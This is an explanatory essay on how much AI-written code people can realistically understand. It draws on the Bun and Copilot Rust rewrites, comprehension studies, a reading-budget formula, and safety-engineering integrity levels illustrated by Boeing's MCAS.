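# Which parts of AI-written software people should still be able to understand

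## What it means to keep a component legible

A component is legible when at least one person responsible for it understands it well enough to predict what it will do and to notice a wrong change. A component is any part of a software system with its own job and boundary, such as the part that reads a file format, the part that decides who may open a record, or the tests. For most of the history of programming, writing a program gave someone at least some understanding of it, because they had to think it through in order to type it. AI systems now write software faster than people can read it, so anyone who relies on that software has to choose which components a person will continue to understand. The components that people commit to keeping legible are the core. The rest are the surroundings, which AI may write without anyone reading them.

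### How much code AI now writes

Two projects from 2026 show the scale. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main language of the web, outside the browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler (the tool that turns source text into a runnable program) rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. The old version had 535,496 lines. Sumner alone supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. For each task, one copy wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the fixes. After eleven days he merged a change that added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in that time, a person would have had to read more than sixty lines a minute, day and night.

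Sumner did not attempt that. He relied instead on a test suite with over a million checks, on making sure that the reviewing copies caught real discrepancies, and on reading "a lot of the code" with the Zig and the Rust side by side. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he is an interested party. The result is in use, though. Simon Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files and the version number of a Bun release that was not yet out.

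GitHub, the code-hosting company, took a slower route with the program that runs its Copilot coding agent, replacing one component at a time and shipping releases throughout. The new version has 800,000 lines, according to Stephen Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work over about three and a half months, using around $120,000 of AI and roughly three weeks of his own time. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can inspect before they go in, and lists human review among the methods. That averages more than 6,000 lines per request. GitHub has also rebuilt its review screen so that it can open a pull request of a million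 lines, as Gimeno explains in *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (2026), but that doesn't mean anyone can review a change of that size.

AI-written code is now the norm at the companies that build the models. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the new production code Anthropic merges. According to *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026), the company's engineers ship eight times more code per quarter, and Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, no longer regards coding as the bottleneck. In April, Google put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving what goes in. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026), which reports that figure, also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals,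 who estimated on average that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines that a team at OpenAI built over five months with no human-written code.

These percentages show who wrote the code, not how much of it anyone understood. Approval is also a poor measure of understanding. Osmani (2026) argues in *Comprehension Debt* that engineers now approve code they do not fully understand, and that their approval is then taken as an endorsement. He uses "comprehension debt" to mean the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands.

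### Code, specification and proof

Source code is the text that a person or an AI writes and a machine carries out, such as `if balance < amount: refuse`. That line might belong to a component that only moves money between two accounts. The component's interface is what other components may send it (two account numbers and an amount) and what they get back ("done" or "refused"). Its specification is a precise statement of what it must do, separate from the code that does it, such as "no transfer leaves either account below zero, and the two balances add up to the same total as before". A test checks one case, such as whether a request to move 150 from an account holding 100 is refused. Formal verification is a computer-checked proof that the code meets the specification for every input, meaning every pair of balances and every amount.

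The specification in this example doesn't forbid negative amounts, so a customer who "sends" minus 50 takes 50 out of the recipient's account. If the recipient has at least 50, neither balance falls below zero and the total stays the same. Code that permits this theft can therefore be proved to meet the specification. Tests have a similar weakness because, according to Osmani, it is impossible to test for behaviour that nobody thought to specify.

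### Four things people mean by legible

The most familiar meaning is that a person can read the code. Sumner planned the Bun rewrite around this, asking for a near-mechanical translation and putting off more natural Rust until later, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new. When code is readable, a person can trace a fault to the line that causes it, judge a change before it runs and make a repair without AI. AI-written code is not always readable. In *Towards Actionable Visualization*, Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2026) regard its readability as a side effect of training on human examples, one that can vary from fragment to fragment. According to a July 2026 essay on the programming site ploeh blog, short methods and descriptive names suit the limits of human cognition, so the reason for them would disappear if humans stopped reading code, and AI systems might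 end up with their own programming languages. The essay offers this as speculation, but it does identify why code is kept readable at present, which is that people still have to work with it.

A person can also read the specification instead of the code. For the bank transfer, the specification is two short clauses, and a reader has a fair chance of spotting the missing ban on negative amounts. Reading it lets a person judge whether the programmers asked for the right thing, but gives little evidence that the code does it unless a proof or very thorough testing ties the two together. Osmani adds that turning a specification into code takes an enormous number of small decisions, so two engineers working from the same one will produce systems that behave differently in ways users may come to care about. A specification detailed enough to settle all those decisions would more or less be the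 program. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* similarly calls the codebase the most faithful specification of a product, because it is what users deal with. Rewrites depend on this, since the old program serves as the specification for the new one, although Engineer's Codex observes that the old program's hidden behaviour is exactly what agents miss.

Osmani's objection seems right about specifications that try to describe a whole product, but it has much less force against a specification that states a single rule. For example, the rule "No account falls below zero" stays one line long even as the code it governs grows.

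People can also understand a component by being able to predict its behaviour from outside, which is how nearly everyone knows nearly all the software they use. The engineers on OpenAI's million-line product work partly in this way. They turn user feedback into acceptance criteria and check outcomes, and they may review individual changes but do not have to. Someone who can predict a component's behaviour can use it, plan around it and notice when it breaks in ordinary conditions. But these predictions cover only the conditions people have met. During the Bun rewrite, Claude left a placeholder number in the part that stores long file names, which cut the maximum from 8.4 million names to 270,272. No user could have noticed the difference until real projects hit the new limit. A comment next to the number marked it as a stand-in, so a person reading that file could have caught the mistake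 before any user did.

Finally, people call code legible when another AI can explain it. Lopopolo's team says code need not match human taste as long as it is correct, maintainable and "legible to future agent runs". When an AI can explain a component, a person can ask it where something happens or what a change would affect. AI reviewers also find real faults. One of Bun's noticed code that freed memory while a library was still using it, even though the code compiled and looked plausible.

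An explanation can still mislead the person who receives it. In *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies*, Rong, Yadavally and colleagues (2026) treat understandability as a relation between a reader and a piece of code, so code that is clear to a model may be obscure to a person. They compared language models' results with 444 assessments of short Java programs by 63 people. The models matched professional developers best and students markedly less well. One measure had a model summarise the same program several times, assuming that consistent summaries indicate understanding. Sometimes the summaries agreed with one another but were all wrong. To check an AI's explanation, a person has to go back to the code, the specification or the running program, and needs to understand enough to do so.

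### Understanding lives in people

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding of the program, which no text can fully capture. He called this understanding a theory, using the word as the philosopher Gilbert Ryle did, to mean an ability. Someone who has the theory can explain how the program relates to the real-world activities it deals with, justify why each part is the way it is, and see how to change the program to meet a new demand.

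In Naur's central case, one group wrote a compiler and a second group set out to extend it, with the full source text, extensive documentation and personal advice from the first group. Even so, the second group kept proposing patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity, and overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group saw the problem at once and could suggest simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had kept developing the compiler without the first group, the original structure was still visible but the additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and gives useful results, and that the death becomes visible only when somebody needs to change the program.

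Osmani retells a case from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey in which a student team, by week seven of a project, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else. This was mainly because nobody on the team could explain why they had designed the system as they had, not because the code was messy.

Lopopolo's team is in effect betting against Naur by writing as much knowledge as it can into files beside the code, since an agent cannot consult a chat thread or a colleague's memory. This has worked up to an internal launch with hundreds of users, though for a time the engineers spent every Friday clearing out poor AI output, before they automated the job. Lopopolo says the team does not know how well the design will hold together over several years, the timescale on which Naur's compiler went wrong.

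Before Bun's translation from Zig began, Claude worked through the source and proposed how long the memory behind every field of every data structure had to last. Much of that had never been explicit in the Zig code, so a patient enough reader can apparently recover more from a program's text than Naur allowed. But Sumner also spent about three hours discussing the translation rules with Claude, read over the resulting guides himself, and chose a style of translation that kept the team's existing theory valid. By the definition used here, much of Bun's new code is probably legible, even though it is unlikely that any one person has read it all. A much smaller program may not be legible if its authors have left.

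### Legible, correct and trusted

A component is correct when it does what its specification requires. It is trusted when something else depends on it, whether or not that trust is justified. Security engineers use the word this way in the term "trusted computing base", which means every component whose failure could break a given security rule. Legibility doesn't imply either property, and neither property implies the other.

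Bun's rewrite shows how legible code can be incorrect. It introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and stopped working), and Sumner traces most of them to code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a single line both performed an operation and checked its result. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust's near-identical equivalent omits the whole line, including the operation, from the version that users receive. Anyone comparing the two lines would have thought they matched. AI-written code can also have the opposite problem and be, as Merino and colleagues put it, "functionally correct and structurally opaque at once".

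People's trust in a piece of software doesn't show that it is legible or correct. Users of OpenAI's million-line product depend on changes that no person had to read. A great deal of other software relied on the last Zig version of Bun, which contained at least 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes.

People come to depend on software well before anyone understands it, often without anyone deciding that they should. In a large system written mostly by AI, people cannot keep every component legible, so they have to decide which ones should stay legible. They also need to know whether those components can limit what the others do, so that a fault in code nobody has read does not become a disaster.

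## How much code people can read and understand

The size of a core depends on how fast people read code, how much they understand afterwards, and how soon the code changes. Programmers measured reading speed decades ago. The experiments on how well people understand AI-written code are small and mostly from 2026.

### How fast people inspect code

Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described how IBM programmers looked for mistakes before testing. Each inspector first studied the material alone to understand it. The team then met, and one member paraphrased every piece of logic aloud. For systems code (the low-level software that runs a computer), Fagan gave rates of 125 lines an hour for the preparation and 150 for the meeting. A team at the insurer Aetna went through a business application much faster, at 709 lines an hour preparing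 and 539 in the meeting. Fagan observed that most teams found fewer errors after two hours, so he advised stopping there and holding at most two sessions a day.

Later figures are similar. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a 1997 course slide, lists 90 to 125 statements an hour for the review itself. A 2008 talk published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, cites a "sweet spot" of about 200 lines per review hour as the classic guideline. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, which describes a vendor-run study, recommends staying under 500 lines an hour and never giving a reviewer more than 400 lines at once, because reviewers found defects less effectively as the amount of code grew. All these rates are old and come from code that people wrote, but 200 lines an hour is still a reasonable middle figure for a rough estimate of review time.

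A group inspection takes far more person-hours than one person reading the code. At Fagan's rates for systems code, each inspector spends about 15 hours on a thousand lines, so his recommended team of four spends nearly 60 person-hours. According to the Washington slide, inspecting a million lines takes about 40 person-years. NASA (2013) requires at least three inspectors, including the author. For AI-written code, the closest thing to a human author is the person who wrote the prompt, who may not know the code well.

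### What people know about code they prompted

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, November 2026) reports an experiment on how well people understand code. The researchers recruited 38 students, academics and professional developers who knew the programming language Java, and 35 finished. The three small tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, turn percentages into grades, and calculate an invoice. Each task needed a single method (a named block of code). Each participant wrote one method unaided, produced another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task fell into which condition, and did not reveal that they were studying comprehension.

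Once a participant's two methods had passed the tests, the experimenter planted four faults in each, such as a number off by one or a reversed condition. The participant then looked for the faults in both methods and in a ready-made solution to the third task, which contained five faults. Participants could see the task description but could not run the code or look anything up.

| | Code they wrote | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
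|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Estimated time per fault found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences in task, order and experience. In that model, the gap between self-written and AI-assisted code is modest and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). The gap between AI-assisted and unseen code is much larger, so people seem to gain a partial understanding of code by prompting for it, judging it and fitting it in.

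Participants took 14 and a half minutes to produce a method with AI and nearly 25 without it, and they then spent only half a minute longer searching the AI-generated method for faults. But they missed one fault in five in the generated code, compared with about one in nine in their own. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how participants had checked the two methods before submitting them, so they apparently did not use the time they saved for extra checking. Ten of the 33 people with usable interviews said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Participants who relied most on the model's code, and who copied most of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each fault.

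Before the search, these 33 people also rated their understanding of their solutions from 1 to 5. The median was 5 for both kinds of code. Eighteen gave both the same rating, twelve rated their own code higher and three rated the AI-assisted code higher. Higher ratings went with faster fault-finding, so the ratings had some value, but such judgments can also be wrong. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) reanalyses older data in which 63 students and professionals read Java methods averaging 38 lines, said whether they had understood them, and answered three questions about each. Readers claimed to understand the method in 304 of 440 cases, but in 89 of those 304 they got at most one answer right. A component is therefore not legible just because someone sincerely says they understand it.

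The experiment by Oertel and colleagues is limited because participants searched only a single, tiny method, and did so soon after writing it. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in self-written code and 34% in AI-assisted code, so the test partly measured memory. The assistant was a fairly small open model with its reasoning mode switched off, and the researchers think a stronger one could widen or narrow the gap. The 66.9% is probably too high for reading unfamiliar code in general, because participants knew there were faults to find and had only one method to search, but reviewers at work can run tests and use a debugger.

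### Reviewing code and learning to review it

Coding agents, which edit files directly, leave people less to do than chat assistants do. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent. The others used a chatbot that gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built more accurate sites but scored much lower on questions about their own code. Everyone then extended their site with only the chatbot to help. The agent users did only slightly better at this, even though they started from better code, and they did worse once the researchers controlled for the quality of that code.

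Careful review seemed to help agent users understand the code. Those who approved edits file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who let edits through by prompting again. Even the careful reviewers scored below the chatbot group's average. These subgroups had only seven and six people, and the careful reviewers knew more about web programming to begin with, so the comparison is only suggestive.

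*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) examined whether people who code with AI gain the skills needed to review code. In the study, 52 programmers, nearly all with at least four years' experience, completed two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI chat assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the unassisted group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on debugging questions. The unassisted group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which is probably how they learned. The assisted group was not significantly faster on average.

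Tom Smykowski objected that the trial measures how people learn a new library, not programming ability in general (InfoQ, 2026). That is fair, but reviewers of AI-written code constantly meet code that is new to them, so the trial is still relevant.

These results suggest that the number of people who can read code well could shrink. In the website study, students with more background knowledge understood their code better whichever tool they used. But with the agent, novices handed in work as accurate as that of experts, so a manager could not tell from the work who was fit to review it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), most interviewees thought that people tend to learn less deeply through AI than through reading, research, and trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, people no longer took implementation questions to senior colleagues, because AI had already answered them. These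 few self-reports don't show that reviewers have lost skill, but they are consistent with the two experiments. A company that will need reviewers in ten years has reason to keep some people writing code.

### What practitioners report

Researchers and programmers use "cognitive debt" for much the same problem as Osmani's comprehension debt. Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, define it as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. On this definition, one person's ignorance does no harm as long as a colleague has the missing knowledge. They reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other practitioner sources, and concluded that the debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. The sources describe harder debugging and knowledge scattered across the team. But the researchers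 searched for terms such as "cognitive debt" and "loss of understanding", so they mostly found people who were already worried, and their review can't establish how common the problem is.

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build coding agents and surveyed 80 more. As writing code took less effort, reviewing it became a larger part of the job, and agents added code faster than developers could understand it. One response described in the paper is to keep the specifications and tests and regenerate the software from them when necessary. This saves people from reading the code, but they still need time to read and understand the specifications and tests.

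Companies with a commercial interest in the subject report similar problems. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) covers a survey commissioned by Undo, which sells AI tools for finding the causes of failures. The survey concluded that the main bottleneck had moved to debugging, comprehension and maintenance. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) cites data from another vendor, Faros, that show a sharp rise in the share of changes merged without review.

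Wheeler argues that teams can no longer tell from the contribution record who understands a component, because people now merge code they may not have read. He goes too far when he calls the record meaningless, since participants in the November experiment found clearly more faults in code they had prompted than in code they had never seen. But those participants had worked with the code. When someone merges a change without looking at it, the team can't tell from the record what that person understands and has to find out another way, such as by asking them to predict what the component will do.

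### The reading budget

At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,675 hours to read the 535,000 lines of the old version of Bun once. That is a year and four months of full-time work, at 2,000 hours a year. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 has 17 million lines, which would take 85,000 hours, or about 42 working years.

Reading everything once is not enough if the code keeps changing. Suppose that the core has L lines, that a fraction c of them changes every month, and that the available readers can cover R lines a month. Each month they have cL changed lines to read. They keep up only if cL is no greater than R, so the largest core they can sustain is:

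L = R / c

Two people who each read for 40 hours a month, at 200 lines an hour, cover 2 × 40 × 200 = 16,000 lines. If a fifth of the core changes every month, the largest core they can sustain is 16,000 / 0.2 = 80,000 lines. Forty hours seems realistic for people who have other work, and is about half of what Fagan's limit of two sessions a day would allow. The next table shows the largest sustainable core, in lines, under different assumptions.

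| Reading speed | 5% changes monthly | 20% changes monthly | 50% changes monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 lines an hour | 200,000 | 50,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 lines an hour | 320,000 | 80,000 | 32,000 |
| 500 lines an hour | 800,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 |

At 200 lines an hour and 20% monthly change, the two readers could keep up with a tenth of a program the size of GitHub's 800,000-line Copilot runtime. Keeping up with all of it would take twenty such readers. A large company could pay for that, so how much code its people can keep up with depends partly on how much it chooses to spend. The rate of change matters just as much. AI makes code easy to change, and if a team lets it change the core twice as often, the same readers can keep up with a core only half as large.

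Readers who start with code nobody understands also need time to reach the limit, because some of the code they have read changes while they read the rest. In the example, if changes are spread evenly across the code, they would understand about 54,000 lines after five months and 71,000 after ten.

The formula leaves out forgetting, so it wrongly implies that people could understand a core of any size if the code never changed. If readers also forget a fraction f of the core each month, the limit becomes R / (c + f). The true value of f is unknown, but at 5% the limit would fall from 80,000 lines to 64,000. Only one person reads each line in the example, so the team could lose half of its understanding if one person left. If both people read everything, they can keep up with only 40,000 lines, even without forgetting.

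A change to one component can also alter what unchanged lines do in another, so reading only the changed lines is not enough. If readers have to reread one unchanged line for every changed one, the limit halves again. Doubling the number of components from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs that could interact from 45 to 190.

Finally, some lines are harder to read than others. The inspectors of Aetna's business application went roughly four to six times faster than inspectors of systems code. Permission checks and the other components that people most want in a core may well be closer to systems code. There is no good formula for adjusting the line count for difficulty, because many measures of code complexity correlate poorly with how well people understand code, as De Silva and colleagues note. Some changes, such as renaming a variable throughout a program, need much less attention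 than the model assumes. But most of the factors the model leaves out make the sustainable core smaller, so 80,000 lines is better treated as an optimistic estimate for two part-time readers.

### Whether AI explanations enlarge the budget

People may not have to read code at 1976 speeds when an AI can explain it to them. Explanations save time in finding the relevant file, learning what an unfamiliar function does or following a request through the system, but people who rely on them may not understand as much.

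In the trial by Shen and Tamkin, two participants who had the AI generate code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86% on the quiz. Three who asked for code and explanations together averaged 68%, seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and four who delegated the work averaged 39%. But the groups who generated code and sought explanations took 24 minutes, close to the unassisted group's average of about 25, while those who delegated took 19.5. In these small, self-selected groups, people who used explanations to understand the code gave up most of the time that AI could have saved them.

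In the website study, six agent users asked for explanations of the codebase. Balepur and colleagues give the example "First, explain the whole project." These six averaged 64% on the comprehension questions, slightly below those who copied the task criteria into their prompts. Perhaps people learn less from a general explanation than from asking specific questions, although the sample is too small to tell.

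The more of an explanation a reader checks against the code, the less time it saves. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that explanations let someone cover 600 lines an hour instead of 200. If the reader then checks a third of those lines at the old speed, the overall pace falls to 300 lines an hour, and the two-person core grows from 80,000 lines to 120,000. If the reader checks two-thirds, the pace is back at 200 and the explanations save no time. The reader has to trust whatever they don't check, and asking a second AI to check it helps less if both AIs make the same mistakes.

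Some of an AI's explanations of its code are much easier to check than others. A reader can check the claim that a particular line sets the limit on transfers by opening the file and looking at that line. Checking that nothing else in the program can change an account balance is harder, because a single overlooked line anywhere could make the claim false. A person checking by reading alone would have to go through the whole program.

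## Choosing by possible harm, as safety engineers do

Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and cars cannot check every component as thoroughly as they would like, so they put the most work into the components that could do the most harm. Their standards assign each component an integrity level based on this potential harm, and the level determines how rigorously people must build and check the component. A team with little time to read code could use the same levels to decide what to read.

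### From a list of hazards to a list of checks

Engineers begin by listing hazards, the ways a system's behaviour could lead to an accident. For each function, they consider what would happen if it stopped, started when it shouldn't, did too much or too little, or acted at the wrong moment. In a car's electric power steering, where a motor adds force to the driver's effort, the hazards would include the motor turning the wheels when the driver hasn't moved the steering wheel, and the motor no longer helping when the driver steers.

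Next they trace each hazard to the components that could cause it. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, describes two ways of doing this for aircraft. A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to the events that could produce it. A failure modes and effects analysis works out the consequences of each possible failure. For unwanted steering, a fault tree would lead to the sensor that measures the driver's effort, the code that calculates the motor's force, the code that drives the motor, and any other program that could overwrite their memory.

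The engineers then grade how bad each hazard is, convert the grade into an integrity level, and look up the checks that the standard requires at that level. A component that contributes to several hazards gets the highest level among them. LDRA, which sells testing tools, describes much the same process for aircraft, except that engineers first set the level from the severity and then allocate it to subsystems.

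### Three grading schemes

Aviation authorities approve aircraft software mainly using the document DO-178C. It assigns software a level based on the worst effect its misbehavior could have on the aircraft (Holloway and Graydon, 2018, *Explicate ’78*). Each level has objectives, which are results the developer must show, such as "the source code complies with the detailed requirements". For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

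| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Usual target rate for the failure, per flight hour | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: typically the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a heavier workload or reduced safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
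| D | Minor: a nuisance the crew can easily handle | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | None | 0 | 0 |

The target rates apply to the whole failure, including hardware, and DO-178C does not convert them into failure rates for code. The number of objectives increases most between levels D and C. At level D, developers mainly have to show that the finished program meets its high-level requirements, which they can do without reading the source code. From level C upwards, they must also examine the design and the source code.

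IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, such as the one that shuts down a chemical plant when pressure rises too far. It has four levels, with level 4 the strictest. Each level has a target range for the probability of failure, which depends on whether the system acts only in rare emergencies or works constantly.

| Level | Average chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour in constant use |
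|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The level depends on the gap between the risk without the safety system and the risk people will tolerate. Suppose pressure would burst a tank once in ten years and the owners will accept one burst in 50,000 years. The shutdown system can then fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which puts it at level 3. Such failure rates make sense for hardware that wears out, but a software fault is either there or not, and testing can't demonstrate the smallest rates. For code, engineers therefore use the level mostly to choose development and checking techniques.

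ISO 26262 adapts this approach to cars. Engineers give each hazard three grades. Severity runs up to S3, for injuries that people may not survive. Exposure runs up to E4, for situations that take up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs up to C3, where fewer than nine in ten drivers could avoid the harm. The standard sets out the resulting levels in a table, but for hazards graded at least 1 on all three scales, adding the numbers gives the same answer:

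S + E + C = 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A

Any lower total gives "QM", for quality management, meaning ordinary good practice is enough. For a motor that steers by itself at motorway speed, plausible grades are S3, E4 and C3, which add up to 10, so the function needs level D, the strictest. If the motor instead stops helping at that speed, the engineers expect nearly every driver to be able to steer with a little more effort. Only the C grade changes, from C3 to C1, so the total falls to 8 and the level is B.

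### How separation and splitting shrink the strictest part

A component that is harmless by itself can still cause harm by disturbing other components. If the program that logs fuel consumption shares a computer with the steering software, a bug in the logging program might overwrite the steering software's memory or take up all the processor's time. All three standards therefore give a component the level of whatever it can disturb, unless the engineers demonstrate that the two are kept separate. ISO 26262 calls this separation "freedom from interference" and DO-178C calls it "partitioning".

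Suppose a car's computer runs 500,000 lines of code, of which 30,000 control the steering. Without separation, all 500,000 lines must meet level D. If 10,000 lines of operating system code reliably keep the programs apart, only those lines and the steering code must meet it, a total of 40,000 lines. The two part-time readers from the earlier example, whose limit was 80,000 lines, could keep up with that.

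ISO 26262 also allows decomposition, which means splitting one safety requirement between independent components. A level D requirement can be split into C and A, B and B, or D and QM. (If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to D as 4, every permitted split adds up to the original level.) The split between D and QM is the most useful for AI-written code. Engineers could write a 3,000-line limiter that cuts the motor's power whenever the force is unsafe, and leave the other 27,000 lines of steering code at QM. The code at level D, including the operating system, would then be 13,000 lines. Backups that take over from a failing component use the same idea.

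Aviation practice is more cautious. If two independent components would both have to fail to cause a catastrophe, both may drop from level A to level B, or one may drop to level C while the other stays at A. An aircraft maker therefore couldn't use decomposition to put unread code behind a limiter, because even level C has 62 objectives, including source-code review.

A split works better the more independent its parts are. If the limiter and the main steering code read the same sensor, a false reading can cause errors in both. Engineers also have to grade the hazard correctly before they split anything, and Boeing's 737 MAX shows how serious the consequences of a mistake can be.

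### How Boeing graded MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, that sensor gave a falsely high reading soon after take-off. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

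Boeing graded unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major" in its hazard assessment. According to *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021), that grade meant the failure could happen no more than once in 100,000 flight hours, a target that a single device can usually meet, and the developers had to work to level C. Level C did not require detailed analysis of how individual parts might fail, so nobody examined the effects a broken sensor would have through MCAS and the other systems that used it. Nobody tested repeated activation either.

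The grade depended on pilots reacting quickly. According to the JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by the FAA, NASA and nine aviation authorities from outside the US, Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so it would have moved it only about 1.1 degrees by then. The reviewers found no studies supporting the FAA guidance behind this assumption, and they cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer. Hampton and Daniels report that one of Boeing's test pilots needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

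Boeing tested the failure in a simulator, but only by moving the stabiliser. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, which in the real accidents also made the control column shake and set off warnings about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions took too little account of how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots.

Boeing also changed MCAS after first assessing it. The original version could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. When tests showed this was too little at low speed, Boeing raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, a movement that takes MCAS more than nine seconds. According to the NTSB, pilots then reassessed the hazards in a motion simulator and Boeing kept its hazard grades, but Hampton and Daniels report no further hazard tests in the simulator. Either way, the stronger version stayed at "major". The JATR found that Boeing had not consistently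 updated its safety assessments as MCAS changed.

The reviewers also objected to how Boeing calculated the risk of a more severe MCAS hazard, graded "hazardous", for which the limit was one failure in 10 million hours. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its range of flight conditions. This meant the system could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit. The JATR noted that this was not standard industry practice, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing test flights.

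The official reviews agree on the main weaknesses. The FAA (2022), in its summary of the aircraft's return to service, lists reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also covers the reliance on one sensor, as well as the fragmented oversight. The JATR found that the documents describing MCAS were so scattered that the FAA could not independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* adds that Boeing did not fully inform the FAA when it made MCAS stronger and let a single sensor trigger it.

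These reviews mainly blamed the grade, the design and the assumptions about pilots. Reading the code more carefully would probably not have helped anyone who took the grade as given. DO-178C offers little protection against a wrong grade because, as Holloway and Graydon observe, it relies on a separate safety process to get the grade right. A grade that is too low can also go unnoticed, because it removes the scrutiny that might have exposed the mistake. At level C, Boeing did not have to do the detailed failure analysis and, according to Hampton and Daniels, the FAA did not audit the software directly. Some Boeing employees saw the danger and raised it, but colleagues did not investigate their concerns thoroughly and sometimes dismissed them.

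The repaired MCAS compares both sensors and turns off if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. A team that sorts AI-written components by possible harm can learn from this case to grade a component again whenever it gains more control or starts to depend on a different input. AI makes such changes quick and easy, so grades could go out of date much faster than they did at Boeing.

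### Whether the standards require anyone to understand the code

All three standards require traceability, meaning that developers can follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and back again. An inspector who finds code that doesn't trace back to a requirement knows something is wrong. But a person or an AI can record every link without understanding much about the software.

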